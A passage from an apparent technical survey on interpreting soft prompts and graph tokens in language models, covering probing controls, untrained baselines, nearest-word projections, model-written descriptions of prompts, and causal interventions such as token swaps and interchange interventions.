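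*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects to the control task even when it is used on words. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best strategy is therefore to memorise each word's label and guess the most frequent label for new words. This means that selectivity compares two tasks that differ in whether a word's label can vary, as well as in whether the labels are real.

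*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes measuring the number of bits needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the vectors. Suppose there are 1,000 graphs, half of them with the edge A–C. Without the tokens, it takes 1,000 bits to send the labels. With them, the sender can send the labels in batches and retrain the probe after each one, so that a batch takes fewer bits when the probe predicts it correctly and confidently. A probe that learns the rule from the first 100 graphs reduces the total far more than one that needs 800, even if both end up equally accurate. The total is therefore lower when the information is easier to extract. Voita and Titov report that this measure doesn't require the tuning that selectivity does.

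### High scores from untrained networks

He, Shen and colleagues show why the untrained network matters. In one of their tasks, a model reads that Lisa and Jane went to the store, that Jane waited and that Lisa gave the ring to somebody, and it should continue with "Jane". A linear probe on the final hidden state of Pythia-6.9B predicted whether the answer was the first or the second name with an accuracy of 0.928 before the model was trained and 1.00 afterwards. Training can therefore explain only a small part of the trained model's score.

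Probes on the untrained network reached an accuracy of 0.86 to 0.89 on three tasks about comparing numbers. He, Shen and colleagues suggest that the probe learned a value for each number from its identity, because individual numbers appeared in both the fitting and the test sets even when pairs of numbers did not. A control with shuffled labels would not have exposed this problem, since probes fitted to such labels stayed below 0.56 on all these tasks. On simple subject–verb agreement, accuracy rose from 0.60 before training to 1.00 afterward, which is much better evidence of learning.

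If a probe can accurately recover the edge A–C from an untrained encoder's tokens, those tokens still contain information about the edge. Comparing with an untrained encoder tests only whether training added that information or made it easier to extract.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, found recoverable information in networks with random weights too. They gave a network nine numbered sentences and added a vector to its activations throughout one of them. They then used a linear probe to identify the altered sentence from the activations at a later position. In the random networks, the probe's accuracy was 31.5% just after the list and 21.5% after 256 more tokens, compared with 11.1% by chance, so the architecture alone carried a trace of the change forward.

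Rubin and colleagues also tested whether a fitted probe works on other text. With its weights frozen, the probe identified the altered sentence in new numbered lists 20.6–28.9% of the time. When they removed the numbering from the same text, accuracy fell to 11.1–12.2%, about chance. The probe had evidently learned something tied to the format. They warn that removing the numbering also shortened the text and changed the distance to the probe's position, so the missing numbering may not be the only cause of the drop. The trace may also have remained in a form that the old probe could not use.

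A similar test for graph tokens would be to fit a probe on one set of maps, freeze it, and apply it to maps with renamed stations. A drop in accuracy would show that the probe depended on the names. Refitting the probe on the renamed maps would then show whether the connections could still be recovered from the tokens.

### Constant tokens and raw features

A probe that receives a constant token can only learn how common each answer is, so if it does better than that, something is wrong with the test. Rubin and colleagues found this problem with their pretrained model when they assigned target sentences as usual but added no vector. The probe still identified the target in 77 of 540 trials (14.3%), and they calculated a probability of 0.014 of scoring at least that high by chance. They could not find the cause, so they drew no conclusion about how training changes the trace. Without this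 control, they might have mistaken part of the probe's score for a real effect.

The comparison with raw features matters most for claims about structure. Suppose a probe predicts adjacency with 80% accuracy from the graph token and 79% from an average of the node features, which does not depend on the edges. Most of the accuracy must then come from learning which stations tend to be connected. Conditional probing offers another test: it gives a probe both the node features and the token, and measures how much the token improves on the features alone.

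The edge list is a different kind of baseline because the token cannot contain any information about the graph that the list lacks. But if a linear probe extracts a shortest route more easily from the token than from the list, the encoder has done useful computation.

### Latent causal probing

Most of these controls replace the vectors or labels with something simpler. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, instead compared the real labels with labels from an alternative world that is equally hard to predict. They trained a language model on programs that move a robot around an 8-by-8 grid. The training text showed the first grid, the last grid and the program, but not the grids in between. They then trained probes to extract the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced a rock after each instruction.

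To construct the alternative, they kept the programs but changed the meanings of three instructions. "Turn right" now turned the robot left, "turn left" moved it forward and "move" turned it right. They recomputed the labels under these rules and trained a second probe on the same activations. If $M$ is the real world and $M'$ the alternative, the measure is

$$\operatorname{acc}(M,M)-\operatorname{acc}(M,M'),$$

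where the first argument is the world that produced the language model's training text and the second is the world that the probe must predict. A probe that simulated the robot by itself should do equally well in both worlds. If it does better in the real one, the language model must have contributed something. The argument requires the alternative to be no harder to probe, which their symmetrical change of rules ensures.

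At steps where the training programs could have ended, a two-layer probe was about 51% accurate, and its accuracy fell by about 15 points in the alternative world. At other steps it was about 58% accurate, but the drop was only about 7 points, so the higher raw score came with less evidence of learning.

A difference of zero is hard to interpret. When Jin and Rinard swapped only left and right, the difference was around zero, which they attribute to the new labels being mostly mirror images of the old ones. With graph tokens, a probe might predict the reachable stations on one-way subway lines equally well under the real directions and under reversed ones. The probe could have learned to work out the answers itself, or the token could contain every connection, from which both sets of answers follow.

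### What a failed probe does not show

The probe may be the wrong kind of predictor, as a linear probe was for the earlier token whose two coordinates had to be multiplied. A more powerful probe can help, but it can also overfit more easily. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), replacing a linear probe with one with a hidden layer raised accuracy from 0.804 to 0.852 in one case and lowered it from 0.560 to 0.525 in another.

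Pooling can destroy the information before the probe receives it. Suppose a prefix has one position for station A and one for station B, and each contains +1 if its station is open and −1 if it is closed. The prefixes (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) describe opposite situations, but both average to zero. A probe that receives the positions side by side can distinguish them, though it has more weights to fit.

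A probe can miss information in the prefix when its target leaves that information out. The text encoder that Di Francesco and colleagues used to represent descriptions cuts off long texts. It truncated none of the descriptions on ExplaGraphs, 14.5% of those on WebQSP and 23% on SceneGraphs. A token could therefore contain an edge from the missing part of a description without that edge improving the token's result in the ranking.

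The scale of the tokens also affects what the probe can use. A ridge penalty of fixed strength suppresses directions in which the tokens vary only slightly, so multiplying all the tokens by ten would let the probe use smaller differences without changing the tokens' content. Rubin and colleagues avoided this by standardising every coordinate on the training data. Without that step, it is risky to compare ranks between systems whose tokens differ greatly in size.

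Finally, there may be too few examples to train the probe, especially for constant prefixes. Di Francesco and colleagues rightly conclude that a successful probe shows that information is present, but a failed one does not show that it is absent. A successful probe must still pass the controls before we can identify what information it found.

### Recoverable but unused information

Even perfect probe accuracy does not show that the model uses the decoded information. Suppose one coordinate of a token is +1 when the edge A–C exists and −1 when it doesn't, and every weight that the frozen model applies to that coordinate is zero. A linear probe would be right every time, but changing the coordinate would never change the model's answer.

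Trained models can come close to this. He, Shen and colleagues describe an early checkpoint of Pythia-1B that wrongly ranks "is" above "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". With the output layer from the end of training, the same hidden state gives the correct ranking. In Rubin and colleagues' test, when a 32-billion-parameter model had been trained on 8.4 billion tokens, a probe on it identified the altered sentence with 98.3% accuracy, while the model's own answers were at chance. The comparison slightly favours the probe, which was trained on 288 labelled trials in each fold, while the model was given no examples. But the result still shows that the model's answers can't be inferred from the probe's accuracy.

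A probe can recover a property even when that property was useless to the model in training. Belinkov describes experiments by Ravichander and colleagues, who trained models on data in which a linguistic property never varied and so could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the resulting models.

Belinkov also reports, however, that Lovering and colleagues found a correlation between how easily a property could be extracted, measured by description length, and whether a model's predictions were consistent with that property. Ease of extraction may therefore help researchers choose which properties to test for use, but it can't replace the test. With the ExplaGraphs tokens, the graph's description was much more recoverable from the new tokens than from a constant one, but computing the token from a different graph did not change accuracy by more than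 the experiment's margin of error. Establishing use requires intervening on the token, for example by removing the probed property.

### Using a prefix as the probe

*Probing via Prompting* instead uses a trained prefix as the probe to investigate a frozen language model. Only the prefix is adjusted, until GPT-2 can take a sentence and one of its words and produce a label such as "noun". Success is meant to show that GPT-2 already encodes parts of speech, but it does not reveal what the prefix contains.

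The experiments compared this method with ordinary probes on pretrained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. They also included a control task that assigned each word a random tag. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Predictor | Pretrained, real tags | Pretrained, random tags | Untrained, real tags | Untrained, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
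| Multilayer probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

The two controls give conflicting results about how much the prefix learns by itself. On the untrained network, the prefix barely beat the 12.58% scored by always giving the most common tag, so it seems to have learned the least of the three. But on pretrained GPT-2, it was the best of the three at learning random tags and had the lowest selectivity, at 20 points.

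*Probing via Prompting* resolves the contradiction by questioning the control task. If accuracy on random tags depended only on the probe, it should be the same on pretrained and untrained networks, but all three probes did worse on the untrained one. Pretrained activations evidently make it easier to memorise a tag for each word, probably because they make the word's identity easy to extract. This is a good reason not to treat accuracy on random tags as a measure of the probe alone.

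The earlier coin-flip and cramming results with random layers make it less clear that prefixes in general learn little by themselves. The prefixes for GPT-2 received only one pass of training and had to make the network output newly added label symbols with fixed random embeddings. They may therefore have failed on the untrained network as much because they were hard to train there as because of any limit on what a prefix can learn.

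Each of these prefixes is also constant and has contents of its own. The part-of-speech prefix may hold little more than a cue for the task, or it may also hold the tag frequencies. We cannot tell which from its accuracy. A second probe could distinguish these possibilities only with a collection of such prefixes, trained on texts with different tag frequencies.

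## Can a prefix be described in words, and what does the description prove?

Training a probe requires many prefixes, but a task usually has only one soft prompt. A description in ordinary language can be produced from that single prompt, and anyone can read it. It is harder to tell whether a fluent description reflects what is in the prompt or comes from somewhere else.

### Nearest words

The simplest way to put a soft prompt into words is to replace each vector with the vocabulary item whose embedding is nearest, usually the one with the highest dot product. Suppose "good" has the embedding (1, 0) and "bracket" has (0, 1). The vectors (0, 1) and (0.9, 1) both become "bracket", but the second also contains 0.9 times the embedding of "good", which later layers can use. Many different vectors therefore map to the same word, and the replacement discards the differences between them.

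Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, proposed that these regions have room for a good prompt for almost any task. Let $\ell(p)$ be the test loss with the soft prompt $p$, let $p^*$ be the best soft prompt of length $L$, and let $\operatorname{proj}(p)$ be the text made of its nearest words. The hypothesis is that for every length, model and dataset there is a small $\Delta$ such that, for any text $t$ of $L$ tokens, some soft prompt $\tilde p$ satisfies

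$$\big|\ell(\tilde p)-\ell(p^*)\big|<\Delta\qquad\text{and}\qquad \operatorname{proj}(\tilde p)=t.$$

The text $t$ may describe a different task or even contradict the one that the prompt performs.

To find such prompts, they added a penalty to ordinary training for moving away from the text's own embeddings, $E(t)$:

$$\ell'(p)=\ell(p)+\gamma\,\frac{\lVert p-E(t)\rVert_2^2}{L}.$$

With $\gamma=0$ this is ordinary prompt tuning, while a large $\gamma$ keeps the prompt very close to the text but makes it far less accurate. They mostly used $\gamma=0.01$. The model was GPT-2 Large, and the 62 target texts were instructions for other tasks and random sentences from a large text corpus. The table gives averages in per cent.

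| Dataset and task | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Relative drop | Word overlap with target text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2: film reviews, two labels | 92.4 | 91.9 | 0.6 | 98.1 |
| SST-5: film reviews, five labels | 50.3 | 49.3 | 2.0 | 94.2 |
| AGNews: topic of a news article | 88.1 | 87.3 | 0.8 | 97.4 |
| Subj: subjective or objective | 90.5 | 89.2 | 1.5 | 95.9 |
| TREC: type of answer a question needs | 88.0 | 86.0 | 2.3 | 86.1 |

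Translated word for word into text, one AGNews prompt was an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts, yet the model classified 89.2% of articles correctly with it. A sentiment prompt translated into a line of computer code. Constraining a prompt to match a true description of its task reduced accuracy about as much as constraining it to match an unrelated text (1.6% against 1.4% on average). On SST-2, the reduction shrank with model size, from 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% for the largest.

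These results show that the words nearest to a prompt don't reliably reveal what it does. Khashabi and colleagues warn that a developer could show customers a harmless-looking projection of a prompt that ranks job applicants unfairly. But their conclusion that soft prompts "don't relate to the task being solved" goes too far. The target texts were irrelevant to the task, so whatever solved it must have been in the prompt's small offsets from the words, which the projection discards.

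The experiment also shows only that misleading prompts exist when someone trains for them. Ordinary training might still leave useful traces in the nearest words, and the examples give slight evidence of this. In an SST-5 prompt that didn't quite match its target, "passive sheep" had become "terrible sheep", and "terrible" is one of the five SST-5 labels. The word also appeared in the line of code. The hypothesis is less well supported for very short prompts, since the overlap fell below 60% for texts of four tokens, although a better search might have found closer matches.

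### Nearest words and image patches

A soft prompt's nearest words can be uninformative even when no one has trained it to make them so. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) describes soft prompts of one to three vectors that help a frozen vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, find objects in specialised images such as aerial photographs. Each vector started as the embedding of a single space character, and after training its nearest words were still close to that starting point. Yet the average detection score over nine datasets rose from 8.9 to 13.1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

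The researchers then replaced each trained vector with its nearest word. The score fell to 9.9, so the words kept about a quarter of the average gain. According to the paper's main text, such replacements retain most of the adaptation, but the figure in its appendix is about 33%, and only for the six datasets where the words beat the baseline. Since the words were so close to a space, a fair comparison would also need the score for the same number of untrained spaces.

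In a model that processes images, each vector can also be compared with its nearest image patch. These patches showed the object only when the question left out its name. This suggests that training puts into a prompt whatever the rest of the input lacks, so a description of one prompt may not hold for another trained on the same task with a different question. Replacing vectors with their nearest patches lowered the score to 5.3, below the baseline. That test used only prompts trained with the object's name in the question, so it doesn't show whether a patch could replace a vector that represents the object.

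### Letting the model write the description

Nearest-word projection handles each vector separately and never runs the model. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, instead let the frozen model write the description. Their method, InSPEcT, runs the soft prompt through the model and stores the activations at its positions in one layer. They then write a second prompt that lists a few other tasks, such as "Identify the emotion expressed in this text: joy, sadness, anger, fear", and ends with a row of x's, one for each soft prompt vector. While the model processes this second prompt, they replace the activations at the x's with the stored ones, in a layer they choose. If the model treats these as the next item in the list, it continues with a description of the soft prompt's task.

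Ramati and colleagues trained 12 prompts for each task, each 7 to 56 vectors long. They scored the descriptions by the share of the task's labels that appeared and by word overlap with reference descriptions. The best descriptions included every label and reached an overlap of 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1. For example, one SST-2 prompt produced the description "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". Average scores rose with the prompt's accuracy and length. They left TREC out of the results because both the prompts and their descriptions were poor.

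They interpret the link with accuracy as a sign that the model understands effective prompts better. But an effective prompt also makes the model more likely to write the task's labels, and both scores are higher when the output contains those labels. When they removed the list of example tasks, an AGNews prompt still produced "World! Business! Technology! Entertainment! Sports!" followed by many other topics, so the labels came from the soft prompt rather than the examples. This looks more like a tendency to write topic names than a description of a task.

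Ramati and colleagues' most interesting test uses SNLI, a dataset in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Some words in the dataset are misleading clues. For instance, "outside" is more common in examples where the answer is yes. They trained ten soft prompts on SNLI and asked which features each one used to choose a label. When a clue word appeared in the output, the model tended to overpredict the matching label, and when none appeared, it had no such bias on average. This is better evidence than a correct task name, because the output predicts a specific error. However, the comparison pools checkpoints from eight rounds of training, and both the clue words and the bias may simply have increased with training. Comparing prompts at the same stage would rule this out. The reported p-value of about $3\times10^{-11}$ is also too small, because many of the data points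 come from the same ten prompts.

### Ten vectors that stand for addition

A small experiment in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* shows how much the wording of the question matters. The researchers trained four soft prompts of ten vectors each to make a frozen 2-billion-parameter model add or multiply the numbers that followed, with no written instruction. Each prompt covered one operation and either one- or two-digit numbers, and the model gave exactly the right answer in 86% to 100% of test cases.

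When the researchers asked the model to elaborate on the vectors alone, it produced fragments of Hebrew, Greek and other scripts. Looking up the nearest words was no more informative, because the nearest vocabulary item was the same rare musical symbol for all 40 vectors, across both operations.

The descriptions were much better when a list of numbers followed the vectors, as in training. When asked for the task prompt, the model described one set of addition vectors as a question about the sum of 53 and 93, and one set of multiplication vectors as "Multiply 6 by 0." The numbers don't determine the operation, so the difference must come from the vectors. This meets the standard for readout, though only for a choice between two operations. However, the model may have been starting to do the calculation in words rather than reporting an instruction that the vectors contain.

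The model could also perform a task that it described incorrectly. With the prompt for adding one-digit numbers, it was 96% accurate, but it most often described the task as continuing a sequence. From the description alone, the researchers would have concluded that the prompt had failed to learn addition.

### A trained translator

In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained a model to translate soft prompts into text. For each of 539 language tasks, they trained a soft prompt of 20 vectors with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then fine-tuned a copy of that model to turn each soft prompt into the written instructions for its task, and tested this translator on 96 other tasks. Because fine-tuning changed the copy's weights, the translator is in effect a probe that outputs text, and a correct translation shows only that information can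 be recovered from the soft prompt.

To check whether the translations were informative, they were given to the original model as ordinary prompts. ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1, measured how closely the model's answers matched the correct ones. The soft prompts scored about 0.7 on average and the translations 0.22, roughly 32% as much. InSPEcT's descriptions reached 13% of the soft prompts' score.

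On the training tasks, the original human-written instructions scored only 0.236, so even a perfect description of the task leaves most of the soft prompt's advantage unexplained. The rest could be knowledge of the answer format, patterns in the dataset or a better way of solving the task. The 32% figure is therefore not the share of a soft prompt's content that the translator recovered. Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that their translator learned to describe a task but not how the soft prompt solves it, since the instructions it learned from describe only the task.

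The score of 0.22 also reflects information from the training examples, not only from the vectors. For each task, the researchers generated ten translations and kept the one that worked best on that task's training examples. Without this selection, the score was 0.18, about a quarter of the soft prompt's.

Some translations gave the right labels but described the wrong task. In one task, the model decides whether one sentence could be the result of another and answers "plausible" or "not plausible". The translator produced both labels but described the task as judging explanations for a "plot hole or inconsistency". It described SST-5, which is about film reviews, as sorting messages into invitations, retweets and other information. Both descriptions are fluent, so a reader can't tell from their fluency that they are wrong.

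Kongsomjit and colleagues also trained a translator just for classification, using synthetic datasets with five related labels each. It named 80% of the labels on new datasets. It named all five labels for a soft prompt that was only 41% accurate at telling apart pity, empathy, compassion, mercy and sorrow. This contradicts the idea that only accurate prompts have good descriptions. A list of labels also reveals little, because the hard part of this task is telling the labels apart.

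### Prompts trained to be describable

Another approach is to train the soft prompt so that the model can talk about it. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (April 2026) is a small study that one researcher published on a personal website without peer review. The researcher trained soft prompts of four vectors to make Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, behave as it does after an ordinary instruction such as "Be concise.", so the correct description was known in advance.

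A soft prompt in the usual place before the user's message removed 97% of the divergence between the model's predictions with and without the instruction. But when asked what the prompt meant, the model gave answers such as "Rewrite." For the instruction to reply in Spanish, its descriptions were in Spanish. The prompt affected the description in the same way as it affected every other answer.

The researcher then trained the vectors in place of the missing word in short phrases such as "Be ___.", "Act ___." and "You should ___." This prompt closed 99% of the divergence, and the model now described it as "Be concise." It described the Spanish prompt, in English, as "Speak in Spanish."

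The study also compared the model's activations in one middle layer using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The written instruction to be concise activated 532 features. The ordinary soft prompt activated 5 of these, and the one trained in phrases activated 36, including features related to brevity. The phrase-trained prompt reproduced the behaviour almost completely while sharing less than 7% of the instruction's features. Either most of those features are unnecessary for the behaviour, or the soft prompt produces it in a different way.

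A third target had no written instruction. The researcher shifted the model's activations towards a dramatic literary persona and trained soft prompts to imitate the result. The ordinary prompt closed 76% of the divergence and the one trained in phrases closed 66%. The model's descriptions of the latter included "Emulate J.G. Ballard." and "Become a conduit for the voice of Iaeb Jagthos", apparently an invented name. The researcher treats such names as a sign that the prompt encodes the idea of becoming a character. They could also come from the phrases used in training, since "Be ___" is often completed with the name of a person or a role. The rise in shared features from 21 to 73 is weak support here, because the soft prompt's active features also rose, from 21 to 92, so the proportion that matched fell.

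The method is closely related to neologism learning, in which Hewitt and colleagues (2025) add a new word to a model's vocabulary and train only its embedding, using examples of a behaviour. They can then ask the model what the word means and test its answer by prompting with that answer instead of the word. Unlike a neologism, which is a single vector, a soft prompt can have several vectors and has no name to use in a question. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* suggests that models can define neologisms because training already places them in ordinary sentences. Hewitt and colleagues did not test that explanation separately.

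Both methods involve vectors trained to behave like words. A model that can define such a vector may still be unable to describe an ordinary soft prompt, and an ordinary soft prompt may not contain anything a word could express.

### Correct descriptions that prove little

A description can be correct without coming from the content of the prefix. Anyone who watches a model label reviews "positive" or "negative" can guess that its soft prompt is for sentiment, without examining the prompt. The model can make a similar guess if the prompt makes it more likely to write those labels in any context. One test is to raise the labels' probabilities directly, with no soft prompt, and ask for a description in the same way. If this description is just as good, the original one is evidence that the prompt steers the model towards certain words, not that it stores a task.

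The method used to describe a prefix can also supply most of the description's content. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* asked its vision model to describe the objects in its training images while the soft prompt was present, then summarised the answers as a written prompt. This prompt scored 12.5 on object detection, compared with 10.8 for the object names alone. But the same procedure without the soft prompt scored 12.2, so the soft prompt accounted for only 0.3 of the 1.7-point gain. Without this control, the whole gain might have been mistaken for content recovered from the vectors. The soft prompt helped on ten datasets and hurt on the other ten.

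If researchers try many settings and keep the one whose output best matches the known task, some of the match will be luck. InSPEcT users must choose which layer to copy from and which to copy into. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 1,024 combinations, and Kongsomjit and colleagues report that most of them produce nonsense. To reduce the role of luck, they chose the combination on one set of tasks and tested it on another. InSPEcT then named no correct labels on their synthetic classification tasks. That may understate what it can do, because they used only 50 examples to choose the combination.

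Comparing each description with other prefixes is a good way to catch both guesses and lucky matches. In one such test, a judge sees five descriptions and the five prefixes' tasks in random order, and tries to pair them. Guessing would get one in five right on average. The tasks should be similar, because "classify the text" fits almost any classification prompt. For prefixes that store documents, the test could use two medical records that differ only in a dosage. "The record of a patient with diabetes" may be true of both, so it would not show that either prefix contains the dosage.

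Descriptions can also omit information that the prompt conveys. For SST-5, InSPEcT often produced only the labels "good", "bad" and "neutral", without "great" or "terrible". Ramati and colleagues suggest that these prompts may not capture the full range of labels. Yet with the same prompts, the model correctly labelled 55.4% of the "great" reviews and 43.1% of the "terrible" ones. Although the model confused neighbouring labels, the prompts still conveyed the two labels missing from the description.

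### Using a description as a prompt

If a description captures what makes a soft prompt work, replacing the soft prompt with the description should work too. Ramati and colleagues tried this with three of InSPEcT's accurate descriptions.

| Task | Description | Accuracy with soft prompt | Accuracy with description |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | A list of topics: world, technology, sports, business, entertainment | 95% | 8.4% |
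| SST-2 | An instruction to identify sentiment as positive, negative or neutral | 90% | 75% |
| Subj | A definition of "subjective" as based on opinion rather than fact | 96% | 62% |

The AGNews result is far below the 25% expected from guessing among four topics. The model probably didn't answer with a topic, since a bare list contains no instruction. Ramati and colleagues note that their descriptions don't always lead the model to produce explicit labels. A description can therefore score low because it is a poor instruction, even if everything in it is true. Adding the same request for a one-word label to every description would distinguish missing instructions from inaccurate descriptions.

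A description such as "Identify the sentiment" may score highly even if the soft prompt only cues a task the model already knew. Facts the model can't already know make a better test here too. A description of a prefix trained on an invented subway map should let the model answer questions about particular connections, which a general remark about subways would not do.

*Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (Patel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging trained prompts by their faithfulness and scrutability. In the everyday sense of these words, a description is faithful if it matches what the prompt does and scrutable if a person can understand it. The projections in the waywardness experiments are scrutable but not faithful, and the musical symbol is neither. The translator's plot-hole description is scrutable but only partly faithful, and a reader would need to test it to find out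 which part is faithful.

Patel and colleagues found in GPT-2 that training prompts to be more interpretable lowered their task performance, and that optimising a proxy for interpretability led to odd behaviour. The Gemma results fit this only partly. Training inside phrases did not hurt the result when the target was "Be concise.", but it closed less of the divergence when the target was a persona with no written equivalent. Interpretability and performance may conflict less when a few words can already capture the behaviour.

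Even a description that passes these tests is only correlated with the soft prompt's effect. Ramati and colleagues suggest testing for causation by editing the description, turning the edited text back into a soft prompt, and checking whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

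## How do interventions test whether the model uses the content?

To intervene on a prefix, we change the vectors the model receives, keep all weights fixed, and measure how the answers change. Unlike a probe or a description, an intervention can establish that the model uses the prefix's content, but only if we know what else the change removed. The table lists the main interventions for a system that gives the model both a graph token and a written version of the graph.

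| Intervention | What the experimenter does | What a change in the answers suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero replacement | Puts a vector of zeros in place of the token | The model needs something in that position |
| Mean replacement | Puts the average training token in place of every token | The model depends on differences between tokens |
| Token swap | Gives one input the token computed for another | The model depends on something in the token that differs between the two inputs |
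| Source swap | Recomputes the token from another graph and keeps the original question | The model depends on what the token contains about the graph |
| Component corruption | Recomputes the token after altering only the nodes, edges or relations | The model depends on that component |
| Text removal | Deletes the written graph from the prompt | The model depends on the text |
| Subspace exchange | Copies only the part of another token that lies along chosen directions | The model depends on that part |

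Di Francesco and colleagues used all of these except subspace exchange.

A token swap replaces the encoder's token with one from another question, while a source swap gives the encoder another graph but keeps the original question. The two differ only if the encoder receives the question as well as the graph. In that case, the token might contain little more than a cue that the question is about a language. A token swap replaces this cue, so it can lower accuracy even if the model uses no information about the graph from the token. A source swap preserves the cue. In G-Retriever, the encoder never receives the question, so the two interventions are equivalent. Because retrieval uses the question to select the graph, the graph also carries some information about the question, and neither intervention can remove the graph's content without removing that information too.

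Di Francesco and colleagues corrupted the nodes by replacing their features with real features from other graphs, and kept the edges. They corrupted the edges by rewiring all of them at random within the same graph, which kept their number constant. They corrupted the relations, such as "to the left of", by resampling the features attached to the edges. A corruption that has no effect is informative only for questions whose answers depend on the corrupted component. For example, rewiring the edges of a scene graph should not change the answer to a question about the colour of a car.

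### Two models with the same score

Suppose the only structure to encode is whether one edge exists. Let $s$ be +1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't, with both equally common. The token is $(t_1,t_2)=(10,s)$, so its first coordinate is always the same. The text provides the number $x=2s$. A model should answer "yes" when $s$ is +1 and "no" when it is −1, and it answers according to the sign of a score:

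- Model A computes $x+(t_1-10)$.
- Model B computes $(t_1-10)+2t_2$.

Model A takes the answer from the text, and Model B takes it from the token. On the original inputs, both scores equal $2s$, so both models are 100% accurate. A probe recovers $s$ perfectly from either model because both receive the same token.

In the table, $s'$ is the value for another input chosen at random. Text removal sets $x$ to zero. A score of zero means chance performance.

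| Test | Token | Text | Model A: score and accuracy | Model B: score and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | $(10,s)$ | $2s$ | $2s$, 100% | $2s$, 100% |
| Zero replacement | $(0,0)$ | $2s$ | $2s-10$, 50% | $-10$, 50% |
| Mean replacement | $(10,0)$ | $2s$ | $2s$, 100% | $0$, 50% |
| Token swap | $(10,s')$ | $2s$ | $2s$, 100% | $2s'$, 50% |
| Text removal | $(10,s)$ | $0$ | $0$, 50% | $2s$, 100% |

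Zero replacement makes both models answer "no" every time, because both need the constant 10. A large drop after zero replacement can therefore occur even if the token works only as a generic soft prompt. Mean replacement keeps the constant and removes the bit, so it affects only Model B.

Mean replacement and a token swap reduce Model B to the same accuracy in different ways. With the mean token, the model has no information about the bit and answers at chance. With a swapped token, it gives the other input's answer with high confidence. Half of the swaps bring in a token with the same bit, so the answer stays the same. If we count only swaps between inputs with different bits, Model B's accuracy is 0% and Model A's is still 100%. Experimenters should therefore record which answer the model gives, not only whether it is right.

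Removing the text shows that Model A needs the text and that the token is enough for Model B. A model whose performance drops without the text may still use its token, since it could need both. A more informative test is to remove the text and then compare performance with the original token and with a swapped one.

### Editing one relation

A model that passes all these tests may still have read only one bit from its token. To test for structure, we need to change one relation, predict which answers should change and to what, and check that only those answers change, and as predicted.

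In a graph with edges A–B, B–C and C–D, an intervention can replace C–D with B–D. The same encoder and projector then convert the edited graph into a token, which the model receives.

| Question | Original answer | Predicted answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Are C and D directly connected? | Yes | No |
| Are B and D directly connected? | No | Yes |
| How many neighbours does B have? | 2 | 3 |
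| How many steps is the shortest route from A to D? | 3 | 2 |
| Are A and B directly connected? | Yes | Yes |
| Are A and D directly connected? | No | No |
| How many steps is the shortest route from A to C? | 2 | 2 |

Moving an edge is a better test than adding one because both graphs have three edges. If the token recorded only density, the model's answers would not change. If the model had only become more likely to say "yes", it would get the question about B and D right but the question about C and D wrong.

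Questions whose answers should change need a separate score from questions whose answers should stay the same. A model that ignores the token gets every question in the second group right, and that group could make up most of the test. If the new token only confuses the model, its answers may change in both groups. Only a model that scores well on both groups has responded to the particular edge.

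If the prompt also contains the written graph, the edited token now contradicts it. The test has three useful versions, which edit only the token, only the text, or both. When both are edited, the model should give all the predicted answers. If it still gets the shortest route wrong, it probably can't calculate shortest routes, and its failure on that question when only the token is edited does not show whether it reads edges.

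A source swap cannot replace this test. Di Francesco and colleagues acknowledge that the swap tests whether the answer depends on pairing the question with its own graph, not whether the model reasons about individual facts. When the whole graph is replaced, there may also be no answers that should stay the same.

The equivalent test for a constant prefix is to retrain it on an edited document. Two training runs on the same document can also lead to different answers, so as a control, the experimenter should train a second prefix on the unedited document and count how many answers change without any edit.

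### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

A simple graph algorithm could produce the predicted answers in the table above. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a general method for comparing a network with an algorithm in this way. Its introductory example is a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. One hypothesis is that the network first adds $x$ and $y$, stores the sum at a location $L$, and then adds $z$.

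To test this, run the network on (1, 2, 3) and on (4, 5, 6). Then run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but replace the activations at $L$ with those from (4, 5, 6). If $L$ stores the sum of the first two numbers, the network should output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, which is the answer to neither original problem. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. In general, the test is whether

$$C^{S\leftarrow a'}(a)=N^{L\leftarrow a'}(a)$$

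for every pair of inputs $a$ and $a'$. The left side is the algorithm's output on $a$ when its variable $S$ has the value from $a'$. The right side is the network's output on $a$ when location $L$ has the activations from $a'$. If the equality holds for every pair and every variable in the algorithm, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, which means that it correctly predicts the effects of these changes although it leaves out most of the network's detail.

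For a prefix, $L$ can be the token itself or a part of it. In the earlier example, the algorithm has one variable, $s$, located at the token's second coordinate. Model B passes on every pair, while Model A passes only when both inputs have the same bit, because the algorithm then predicts no change. Model A fails on every pair for which the algorithm predicts a change, which Geiger and colleagues call impactful pairs.

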